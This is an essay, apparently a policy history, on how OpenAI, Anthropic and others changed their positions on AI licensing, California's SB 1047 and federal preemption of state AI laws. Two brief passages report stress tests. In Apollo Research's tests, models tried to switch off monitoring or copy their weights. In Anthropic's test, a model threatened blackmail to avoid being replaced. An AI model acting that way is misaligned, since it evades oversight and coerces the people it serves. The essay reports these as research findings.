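Research between the two hearings gave some support to both sides. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment with 100 people who had some training in biology, which found that GPT-4 gave them at most slight help in planning a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. But in September 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for helping with chemical and biological weapons, up from low for its previous flagship. In February 2025 it warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

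In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that leading models sometimes tried to switch off monitoring, or to copy what they took to be their own weights, the numbers that make up a model. Apollo had designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results were not evidence that models would do this in ordinary use. But when Altman told Kennedy what a licensing agency should test for, he gave almost the same danger as an example.

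Altman cited none of these findings in May 2025. He wrote in general terms that AGI would create new risks, and told senators that OpenAI was proud of its safety record. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did mention that someone might use a model to make a biological weapon.

OpenAI had one strong piece of evidence, its experience running ChatGPT for more than 500 million people a week. Altman argued that releasing models gradually lets society adapt and helps developers find problems, but he had made the same argument in 2023 alongside his request for licensing. His original plan would also have exempted existing models, so their safe use is little evidence about whether more dangerous ones need a licence.

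### Experience, China, politics and money

Altman's remark about learning how the world works is too vague for an outsider to check, but his complaint about Europe is more specific. He told senators that OpenAI staff joked about launching products "not available in the EU" because of a long process before release, which could leave European users months behind. Such delays are a real drawback of prior approval. But OpenAI had mentioned the burden of official assessments in its 2022 white paper, before Altman asked for licensing, so this drawback can't have been a new discovery. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also took effect only in August 2025, so the delays he described probably had more to do with other European rules, such as privacy law.

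Competition with China is a more plausible reason. A licence that delays American models but not Chinese ones does more harm when the American lead is small, and the lead had shrunk since 2023. But Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek, the newest evidence of this, was "not a huge deal". Chinese competition was also not new to him. Graham had raised it at a hearing in 2023, and Altman had responded by calling for controls with global effect. Earlier in that hearing, he had said that American power over the chip supply could help to set international standards.

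The politics had changed more clearly. In May 2023, senators of both parties, including Durbin and Graham, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By May 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the committee's chairman was attacking even voluntary guidance. In both hearings, Altman agreed with the senator who questioned him about licensing. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

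Microsoft's record gives that guess some support. Smith, whose company had backed licences in 2023, agreed with Altman in 2025 and warned against "pre-approval requirements". Microsoft was highly profitable, so it did not share OpenAI's need to raise money, but it faced the same change of government. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft was also a large investor in OpenAI and sold its models. Smith also kept more of his old position than Altman did. At the end of the hearing, he named "pre-release reviews" as a matter on which the federal government should lead.

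OpenAI's finances pushed in the same direction as politics. In May 2023 Altman told senators that he would love people to use ChatGPT less, because OpenAI did not have enough chips. Delaying a new model would have cost the company relatively little then. By the 2025 hearing its valuation had risen tenfold, to $300bn, and it was helping to lead Stargate, a $500bn project to build data centres. It was also trying to complete a restructuring, and part of SoftBank's investment depended on it. If a regulator had held back a model indefinitely, OpenAI would now have lost much more money.

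Neither explanation accounts for Altman's lack of enthusiasm for NIST. Technical standards would have placed little burden on OpenAI, and three other executives endorsed them before the same senators. Altman may simply have believed the reason he gave, that a bad standard adopted too early can set an industry back.

OpenAI risked more with its 2023 position than with its 2025 one. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman recalled that after his first testimony he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI. If he believed that, he was asking for a constraint he thought Congress might impose, although no licensing bill was close to passing. He risked nothing by opposing prior approval in 2025, since the chairman already agreed. His opposition was also consistent with OpenAI's lobbying that March, when the company asked the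 White House for relief from state AI laws.

Altman became more cautious about regulation before Trump won the 2024 election. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he said he was very nervous about regulatory overreach, but he still supported an international agency to ensure that developers tested the most powerful systems. Trump's victory may well explain, however, why Altman didn't ask for an agency at all when he testified to the Senate in May 2025.

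## Anthropic and California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, nine months after Altman asked Congress to require licences. The bill was milder than Altman's proposal because developers could release a model without permission. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after the legislature amended it.

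### What the bill required

Anthropic was responding to the 3 July version of the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100m in computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further, with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. From 2027 a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change the thresholds for the number of calculations but not the $100m cost threshold.

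Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly, along with any copies the developer controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The protocol had to specify the tests and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

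Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

The state could enforce these duties before anyone was hurt. California's attorney general could sue over any breach and seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, or up to 30% for later breaches. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum fines were $10m and then $30m. Courts could order a model shut down or deleted only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The Frontier Model Division would write safety guidance, which developers had to consider, and advise the attorney general on possible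 violations.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July Anthropic sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that frontier developers should have safety protocols, but it objected to the state deciding what a good protocol contained. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic expected a new agency with no experience building frontier models to do worse.

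Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would intervene before any harm occurred only if the developer had no protocol, violated the one it had or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a weak protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist.

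The letter made 16 separate requests. The California State Legislature's final text fully adopted four, partly adopted eight and refused four.

| Anthropic's request | Its reason | Outcome in the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best | Partly adopted: most fines require harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general can seek a court order over any breach |
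| Consider a protocol's quality when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Gives developers a reason to write good protocols | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Its mandate is broad and vague | Partly adopted: an existing agency takes over guidance and sets binding rules for audits |
| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices for models and computing | Unrelated to catastrophic risk | Adopted |
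| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Duplicates federal requirements | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Broader wording could lead to leaks of company secrets | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Could reach thousands of businesses, even food vendors | Partly adopted: contractors' staff keep protection but use the developer's reporting process |
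| Ease the demand for exact, repeatable test plans | Methods are still changing, and training can take months | Partly adopted: developers record specific tests before release, not before training |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has done so | The wording might have prevented this | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Not essential to the bill's aims | Adopted |
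| Exclude authorised military and intelligence work from critical harm | Belongs to federal policy | Partly adopted: exempts work where the duties strictly conflict with a federal contract |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Too vague | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the Division | The Division would no longer exist | Partly adopted: developers publish it, but also send it and yearly statements to the attorney general |
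| Cover fine-tuning only above $10m or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Limits the duties to larger companies | Partly adopted: sets a $10m minimum only |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Deletion could destroy a very costly asset | Partly adopted: no longer names deletion as a remedy, but courts may order other relief |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, not 72 hours | A short deadline distracts people who are handling the incident | Refused |

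Wiener announced most of these changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the new limit on fines addressed concerns about premature enforcement. Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Yearly outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and the bill no longer limited court orders to cases of harm or imminent risk. Calvin noted that California law already reserves such orders for acts that threaten irreparable injury.

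On fines, though, the final bill was more lenient than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic would have let the state fine a lab before any harm occurred if the lab published no protocol or lied about the one it had. Under the final text, the attorney general could ask a court to order such a lab to comply, but the bill's main fines applied only once there was harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic therefore can't have been the only reason the bill lost so much of its early enforcement.

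### The letter of 21 August

In the letter to Newsom, which Amodei signed, Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. In its view, the bill's main benefit was requiring every large developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had none, and Anthropic wrote that nothing prevented the others from misleading the public about theirs.

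Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. The agency that inherited the Division's work would issue nonbinding guidance but also shape mandatory audits, and Anthropic feared the combination could bring back the detailed rules it had opposed. It also disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. The letter listed its requests on cloud customers, incident deadlines and whistleblowers as unmet.

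In July, Anthropic had promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of the company's proposed changes, and had said it might or might not do so if the legislature made only some. Its qualified August letter, which set out pros and cons for Newsom without asking him to sign, was consistent with those terms.

In the letter, Anthropic also gave reasons not to wait. It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It added that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once developers had established which practices worked.

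### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day, also taking the amendments into account. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, a position it developed much further in 2025. It also argued that national security agencies should handle weapons risks, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state bodies overseeing safety protocols for weapons risks. But it did not suggest any amendment that would have won its support.

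In a June letter, Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties for open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta lets people download its models, so it had more reason than most companies to fear being held responsible for what others did with them. Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters.

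Trade groups still opposed the bill after the amendments. On 22 August, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto it. The next day, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter saying the changes left most of the bill's main problems in place. The first problem listed was "untenable" liability for developers, the part of the bill that Anthropic most wanted to keep.

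Some people who were not selling AI agreed with Anthropic that the science was immature. House Science Committee Democrats told the speaker of the California Assembly that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem and that the standards and tests the bill relied on were underdeveloped. They concluded that the bill was a mistake, while Anthropic wanted developers to choose their own tests for now.

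Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and wrote that he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI was building large models, so the bill would probably have imposed duties on it too. His support therefore counts against the theory that a lab's position follows directly from its compliance costs. It is weaker evidence that he was willing to sacrifice profit, because a social media post required little of him and the bill would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

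Some people inside the labs disagreed with their employers. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Many had presumably seen more of their companies' work than the public had, so inside knowledge could lead people to support the bill as well as oppose it. However, the signers were a small, self-selected share of the labs' workforce, and the former employees had less to lose by signing.

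### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to another copy of the encyclopedia article. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

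Newsom's objections differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had praised the bill for focusing on developers with substantial resources, while Newsom was troubled by the thresholds that spared start-ups. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He shared the concern about immature science, and wanted any law to rest on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

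Wiener responded that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, Fortune reported.

### Anthropic's case for targeted regulation

The following month, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months, citing how quickly models were improving. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, the best score it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 13.5% in March 2024 and 49% in October 2024. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to the human experts' 81.2%.

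These tests measure skill at programming and science, so high scores don't prove that a model can help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that frontier models still gave would-be makers of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons relatively little help beyond existing software and the internet, but said that this help was growing rapidly. The highest scores on both tests came after the August letter, so although they could justify greater urgency in October, they could not have caused Anthropic's move towards SB 1047 that summer.

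In the post, Anthropic answered one of Newsom's objections without naming him. It argued that regulating AI by its use made little sense for products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people can use the same system for almost anything. It added that the underlying model was the easiest thing to track, because building one takes so much money and so many chips.

Anthropic wanted developers to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check that they were accurate. It also wanted incentives to make those policies effective, and simple, narrow rules. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop. It no longer mentioned liability, which in July it had called the core of its proposal. It suggested that regulators might set the standards a safety policy must meet, whereas in July it had asked for the content of those policies to be left to companies.

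### Did Anthropic change its view, or did the bill change?

The letters support the first reading, because in August Anthropic assessed the bill's new text against its July conditions and listed what was still missing. Nothing it said in August depended on a discovery about AI made in the four weeks between the letters. The bill had changed substantially in that time, which is enough to explain why Anthropic viewed it more favorably.

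Critics saw the same events as a company bargaining down a law that would bind it. In August, The Nation (2024) complained that AI companies wanted regulation, "but just not this regulation". Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* said SB 1047 had come out of committee with "a little less teeth" after Anthropic's suggestions. Wiener defended the changes as "very reasonable" and said they addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and many others, according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024).

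The July text supports the critics' account more than the one in Anthropic's letter. Anthropic presented liability as a replacement for early enforcement, but the July bill already let the attorney general seek damages. It also required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions comparing a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. Anthropic's clause on protocol quality therefore mostly strengthened an existing provision. In return, Anthropic asked the state to give up most of its power to punish a company before harm occurred.

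Several of Anthropic's requests, such as a longer reporting deadline, would have saved it money or trouble while doing little for deterrence. The pricing rule would have applied to Anthropic's sales of access to Claude. That rule and the customer checks would also have applied to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic. Removing both requirements would have suited all three companies, although Anthropic had a fair point that uniform prices don't prevent catastrophes.

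Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower rules is the hardest to reconcile with its own theory. The bill let employees report a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. According to LAist, legislators had widened this section in June, soon after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter and Vox reported on how OpenAI treated departing staff. If companies write their own protocols and the state doesn't check the contents, employees may be the only people who know that a protocol is weak. Anthropic wanted to protect employees who reported lies or broken promises, but not those who reported that a company was faithfully following a bad plan.

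By Anthropic's reasoning, other requests would have improved the bill. Publishing protocols would have let outsiders compare them, and clearer rules on outside testing would have helped find problems before release. Linking liability to a protocol's quality would have given developers a reason to write a good one. It would also have favoured Anthropic, which had published the first such policy and could expect a court to judge it favourably against those of its rivals. Abolishing the Division and most early fines would have both lowered Anthropic's costs and kept an inexperienced agency from writing poor practices into law.

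The size of the fines suggests they were not Anthropic's main worry. A $10m fine would have been about 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2024. Unpredictable demands from a new agency could have cost more, especially if a dispute over testing delayed a release.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent than Anthropic suggested, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a model helped cause $50bn of damage, a developer worth $18.4bn, as Anthropic was in 2024, could pay little more than a third of it even if it sold everything. Fines imposed before any harm occurs don't have this problem, because they are small enough to pay. In its August letter, Anthropic partly addressed this objection by suggesting insurance regulation, or private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, as other ways to encourage care.

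The critics' account explains Anthropic's conduct after the amendments less well. By 15 August the company had obtained much of what it wanted, and it could have stayed neutral while Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill. Instead it told an undecided governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A lab that cared only about its own costs would have had little reason to do that, although a sincere supporter might have asked him to sign. Anthropic's bargaining helped weaken the bill, but its conduct in August is consistent with wanting some version of it to pass.

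Anthropic's later position is some evidence that "too early for detailed rules" was not an excuse in 2024. Anthropic could have kept making that argument, but in 2026, within the two to three years that the August letter had suggested, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. That power would cover only four kinds of risk, but a lab with large computing contracts has good commercial reasons to avoid it.

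In the same essay Amodei recalled having "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He wrote that when companies give themselves a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks may be missing from the list. This matches what Anthropic told Wicks about its own policy in 2024. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach for that period, and the company endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill, in September 2025. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic had asked for more than transparency. It warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval.

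## OpenAI and federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government from state laws on frontier safety. Ten weeks later the House of Representatives passed a much broader ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Critics often treat the two as the same policy despite their difference in scope. OpenAI's proposal would also have put very little in place of the state laws it removed.

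### What OpenAI proposed in March

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned national strategy, the AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's response, Lehane (2025) listed preemption first among his proposals. His plan began with a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through a remade version of the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration later turned into CAISI.

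Through the partnership, the government would learn about risks and new capabilities and could test models at secure federal sites. It would also compare American models with foreign ones and coordinate technical standards for national security risks. In return, participating companies would get classified threat intelligence, protection for information they shared and an easier path to government contracts. They would also receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

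In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. The administration could therefore set up the partnership, but it could not deliver the promised relief from state law on its own.

OpenAI's text supports a weak version of the idea that relief from state law should be a reward for submitting to federal testing. Only companies that joined its proposed partnership would qualify, so any others would still have to obey state law. But Lehane did not say what taking part involved. He named no tests that companies had to run, standards their models had to meet or consequences for failing. On this wording, a company might have qualified just by sharing some information. Elsewhere in the document, he wrote that developers should follow clear technical standards and be held accountable when they don't, but his partnership had no means of enforcing this.

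The scope was also unclear. The preemption clause covered only frontier model security, yet Lehane presented the partnership as a way to give companies relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Many of those bills dealt with other subjects, such as political deception and fake intimate images.

### Ball's criticism and Lehane's explanation

In *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, Nguyen (2025) quoted Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, as saying that OpenAI's preemption proposal confused him. Nguyen pointed out that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace what the states were working on. This criticism carries some weight because Ball supported preemption. Ball and Rozenshtein had argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (June 2024) that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves.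 Ball later published his own plan for preemption with federal rules attached, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, and joined OpenAI in 2026.

Lehane explained the missing framework in terms of incentives. In a Bloomberg interview that Insurance Journal republished, he said part of the reason to let the government review models should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be far worse than federal oversight. This makes some sense, because companies need a reward for joining a voluntary programme, and an exemption from state law is worth more when the states have strict laws. The plan therefore depended on states continuing to regulate companies that stayed out, since a blanket ban on state laws would have removed the main reason to join.

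The explanation is weaker on the quality of federal oversight. Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the proposed framework would not set rules and that the administration had gutted the AI Safety Institute through mass firings. Even a well-staffed institute could have tested only what companies brought to it. Lehane proposed no federal version of the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed.

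### The ten-year moratorium

The idea of pausing state AI laws predates OpenAI's submission. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces it to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. In its comments on the Action Plan, the trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic.

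The House passed a much wider version on 22 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that this would override more than 200 existing state laws. Forty state attorneys general warned that it would nullify protections against deepfakes, discriminatory rent-setting algorithms and scam calls.

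According to Obsolete, Congress had almost never preempted state laws without replacing them. When it preempted state laws on food labels in 1990, for example, it substituted its own. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but he became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but everything in it must affect the budget. Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500m of new broadband money. A state that took any of this money and then enforced its AI laws would risk its share of a $42.5bn broadband programme. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, allowed this, which surprised many insiders.

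Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about how the moratorium would affect children online and musicians in Nashville. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on those subjects. But 140 mostly left-leaning groups argued that the vague wording would let companies challenge almost any state law in court, and Trump allies such as Steve Bannon also objected. Blackburn gave up on the compromise and proposed removing the moratorium altogether, which the Senate agreed to on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

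That margin overstates the opposition. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, report that Republicans dropped the provision once it was clear they lacked the votes, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, possibly by mistake, after four in the morning.

### What the labs said about it

| Company | Request to the White House, spring 2025 | During the moratorium debate |
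|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption of state frontier safety laws for companies in a voluntary partnership | Altman and Lehane defended preemption in public |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models focused on national security | Did not answer a reporter's questions; its lobbyists reportedly pressed the Senate for the ban |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | As Google; also funded a group that advertised for the ban |
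| Microsoft | No mention of preemption | As Google |
| Anthropic | No mention of preemption | Amodei opposed the ban in public |

Field (2025), in *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban*, counts Altman among the moratorium's supporters, though his recorded remarks are more general. In June he told the *Hard Fork* podcast that he still wanted some regulation, but that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". He worried that AI would overtake any rule that took years to write, and preferred adaptive regulation that targeted risky capabilities. Lehane supported preemption in a LinkedIn post the same month. Neither man endorsed ten years without rules in these remarks, but both defended preemption while Congress debated a version that lacked even the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed.

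Google, Microsoft and Meta said little about the ban in public but apparently lobbied for it in private. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* relays a *Financial Times* report that lobbyists for those three companies and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it. The head of INCOMPAS, a trade association that includes all four companies, lobbied for it too. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. A lobbyist who opposed the ban told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted it but feared that asking for it directly would look greedy. The lobbyist had an interest in saying so, but the other reports are consistent with this account. Microsoft's involvement is the most surprising because it had not formally opposed SB 1047.

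The best business argument for the ban came from a coalition of trade associations. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), they argued that companies want to sell one product nationwide, so a strict law in one state limits what people can buy in the others. This is a real problem, and voters in the other states have no say in that law.

The coalition also cited more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year, but this is less persuasive because Field reports that states had enacted or adopted just over 75 measures by June. When Obsolete asked supporters of the ban for state laws that contradict one another, one pointed to 57 definitions of AI but gave no case where one state required what another prohibited. A company can usually comply everywhere by following the strictest rule, though it pays more to do so.

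### Anthropic's public opposition

On 5 June Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He called the motives behind it understandable and shared the worry about inconsistent state laws. His main objection, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, was that AI was advancing too quickly for such a long moratorium. He believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that nobody could predict what the world would be like in ten. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with no national policy and no states able to act.

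Amodei cited as evidence of risk a test that Anthropic had run a few weeks earlier. Its newest model, which had access to a user's emails, learned that the user planned to replace it and threatened to reveal his affair unless he changed his mind. Amodei used the example to argue that developers should have to publish what they find. The scenario was artificial and designed to put the model under stress, so it does not show that models behave this way in ordinary use. It also has no direct bearing on whether states or Congress should make the rules.

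Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to require AI companies to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results. In the meantime, states could pass similar, narrow laws, which the federal standard could later supersede. Like OpenAI, he was willing to accept preemption, but only in exchange for a binding federal rule. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the op-ed but told Field that Congress's record over the previous ten years gave little hope of such a standard.

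### The executive order of December 2025

By August, after the Senate vote, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pushing the White House and Congress to restrain state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed that autumn. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

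In the order, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told officials to act against state AI laws until Congress created one. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband money. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on model outputs. He asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would leave in place state laws on child safety, most data centre matters and the states' own use of AI.

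Three days before Trump signed the order, National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) argued that states could quote OpenAI's March footnote in court, because a company that stood to benefit had admitted that only Congress could override their laws. This made the footnote awkward for the administration, though a judge would be unlikely to give much weight to a company's reading of the Constitution. The order did not itself cancel any state law. It relied on lawsuits and funding conditions, which may fail for other reasons. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warned that the administration's likely legal theories might face significant obstacles. But the footnote was correct on the main point, since companies still had to obey state laws until a court or Congress said otherwise.

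### Lehane's routes to a national standard in early 2026

On 19 December, eight days after Trump signed the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul nonetheless signed the RAISE Act, which imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties on large frontier developers. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) note in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that the act will closely match California's SB 53.

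OpenAI adjusted to this quickly. In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, a Fox News op-ed that February, Lehane (2026) praised both states for moving towards a common approach, which he called "harmonization". He combined three ways of reaching a national standard: the federal government would set one rulebook for the most powerful systems, CAISI would test those systems before companies released them widely, and large states would write matching laws that served as a de facto standard alongside federal action. States would keep authority over consumer protection, civil rights, and the use of AI in schools and workplaces.

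This divided state and federal roles more clearly than OpenAI had in March 2025, when Lehane asked for relief from hundreds of bills on every subject. He also gave a new reason for federal control. He wrote that states acting alone often have to rely on liability after harm has occurred, while the federal government has the expertise and classified systems to prevent it. That is a fair point about weapons risks, but it doesn't describe the laws he was praising, which impose duties before any harm occurs.

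His main analogy in the op-ed compared AI to cars, for which the federal government requires testing, seatbelts and airbags. He did not ask for compulsory testing of AI models, but the comparison makes little sense without it. In March 2025, he had asked for a voluntary partnership. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. By then, OpenAI was asking for preemption together with a federal framework.

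### What was new in 2025

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and told the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it preferred federal oversight. In March 2025, it asked the federal government to override state AI laws in general, and it no longer asked for federal regulation to replace them.

Nguyen cites a count by the consultancy MultiState of 893 AI bills in 48 states less than 80 days into 2025, compared with 734 in all of 2024. Most bills never become law, but a company can't know in March which ones will, so the increase gave OpenAI a good reason to ask for preemption that spring. It gave no reason to make the federal rules voluntary, because a binding federal law would also have ended the patchwork of state laws.

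Competition with China could explain both changes, since binding federal rules might slow American labs as much as state ones. Lehane argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. But if rivals catch up within months, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues, a country that gives up safeguards for speed gets only a brief lead. Amodei also wanted America to beat China, but he opposed the moratorium. Ball told Nguyen that nearly everyone trying to influence policy in Washington had found that mentioning China was a good way to get attention. OpenAI may have believed the argument, but it would have had reason to use it even if it didn't.

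A political explanation fits both changes better. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation. The White House would probably have rejected a company's request for binding federal rules, but it was receptive to requests for relief from state rules. Lehane came close to saying this when he told Axios that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going".

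In the same interview he gave a different explanation, that people had learned more about AI and companies like OpenAI had become comfortable with releasing it responsibly. He cited no test results to support this. OpenAI had warned about biological threats a month earlier, which gave it more reason to want binding oversight, so new evidence about risk is a poor explanation for dropping the request.

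OpenAI's finances made preemption more valuable to it. By October, OpenAI (2025) was telling the White House that its Stargate sites represented over $400bn of investment over three years. A state law that delayed a model would have put some of the expected revenue at risk. But OpenAI also had a financial reason not to single out a California bill for criticism, because the state's attorney general could have challenged its restructuring. Finances may have made OpenAI push harder for preemption, but they do not explain why Google and Meta, which did not depend on outside investors, made similar requests.

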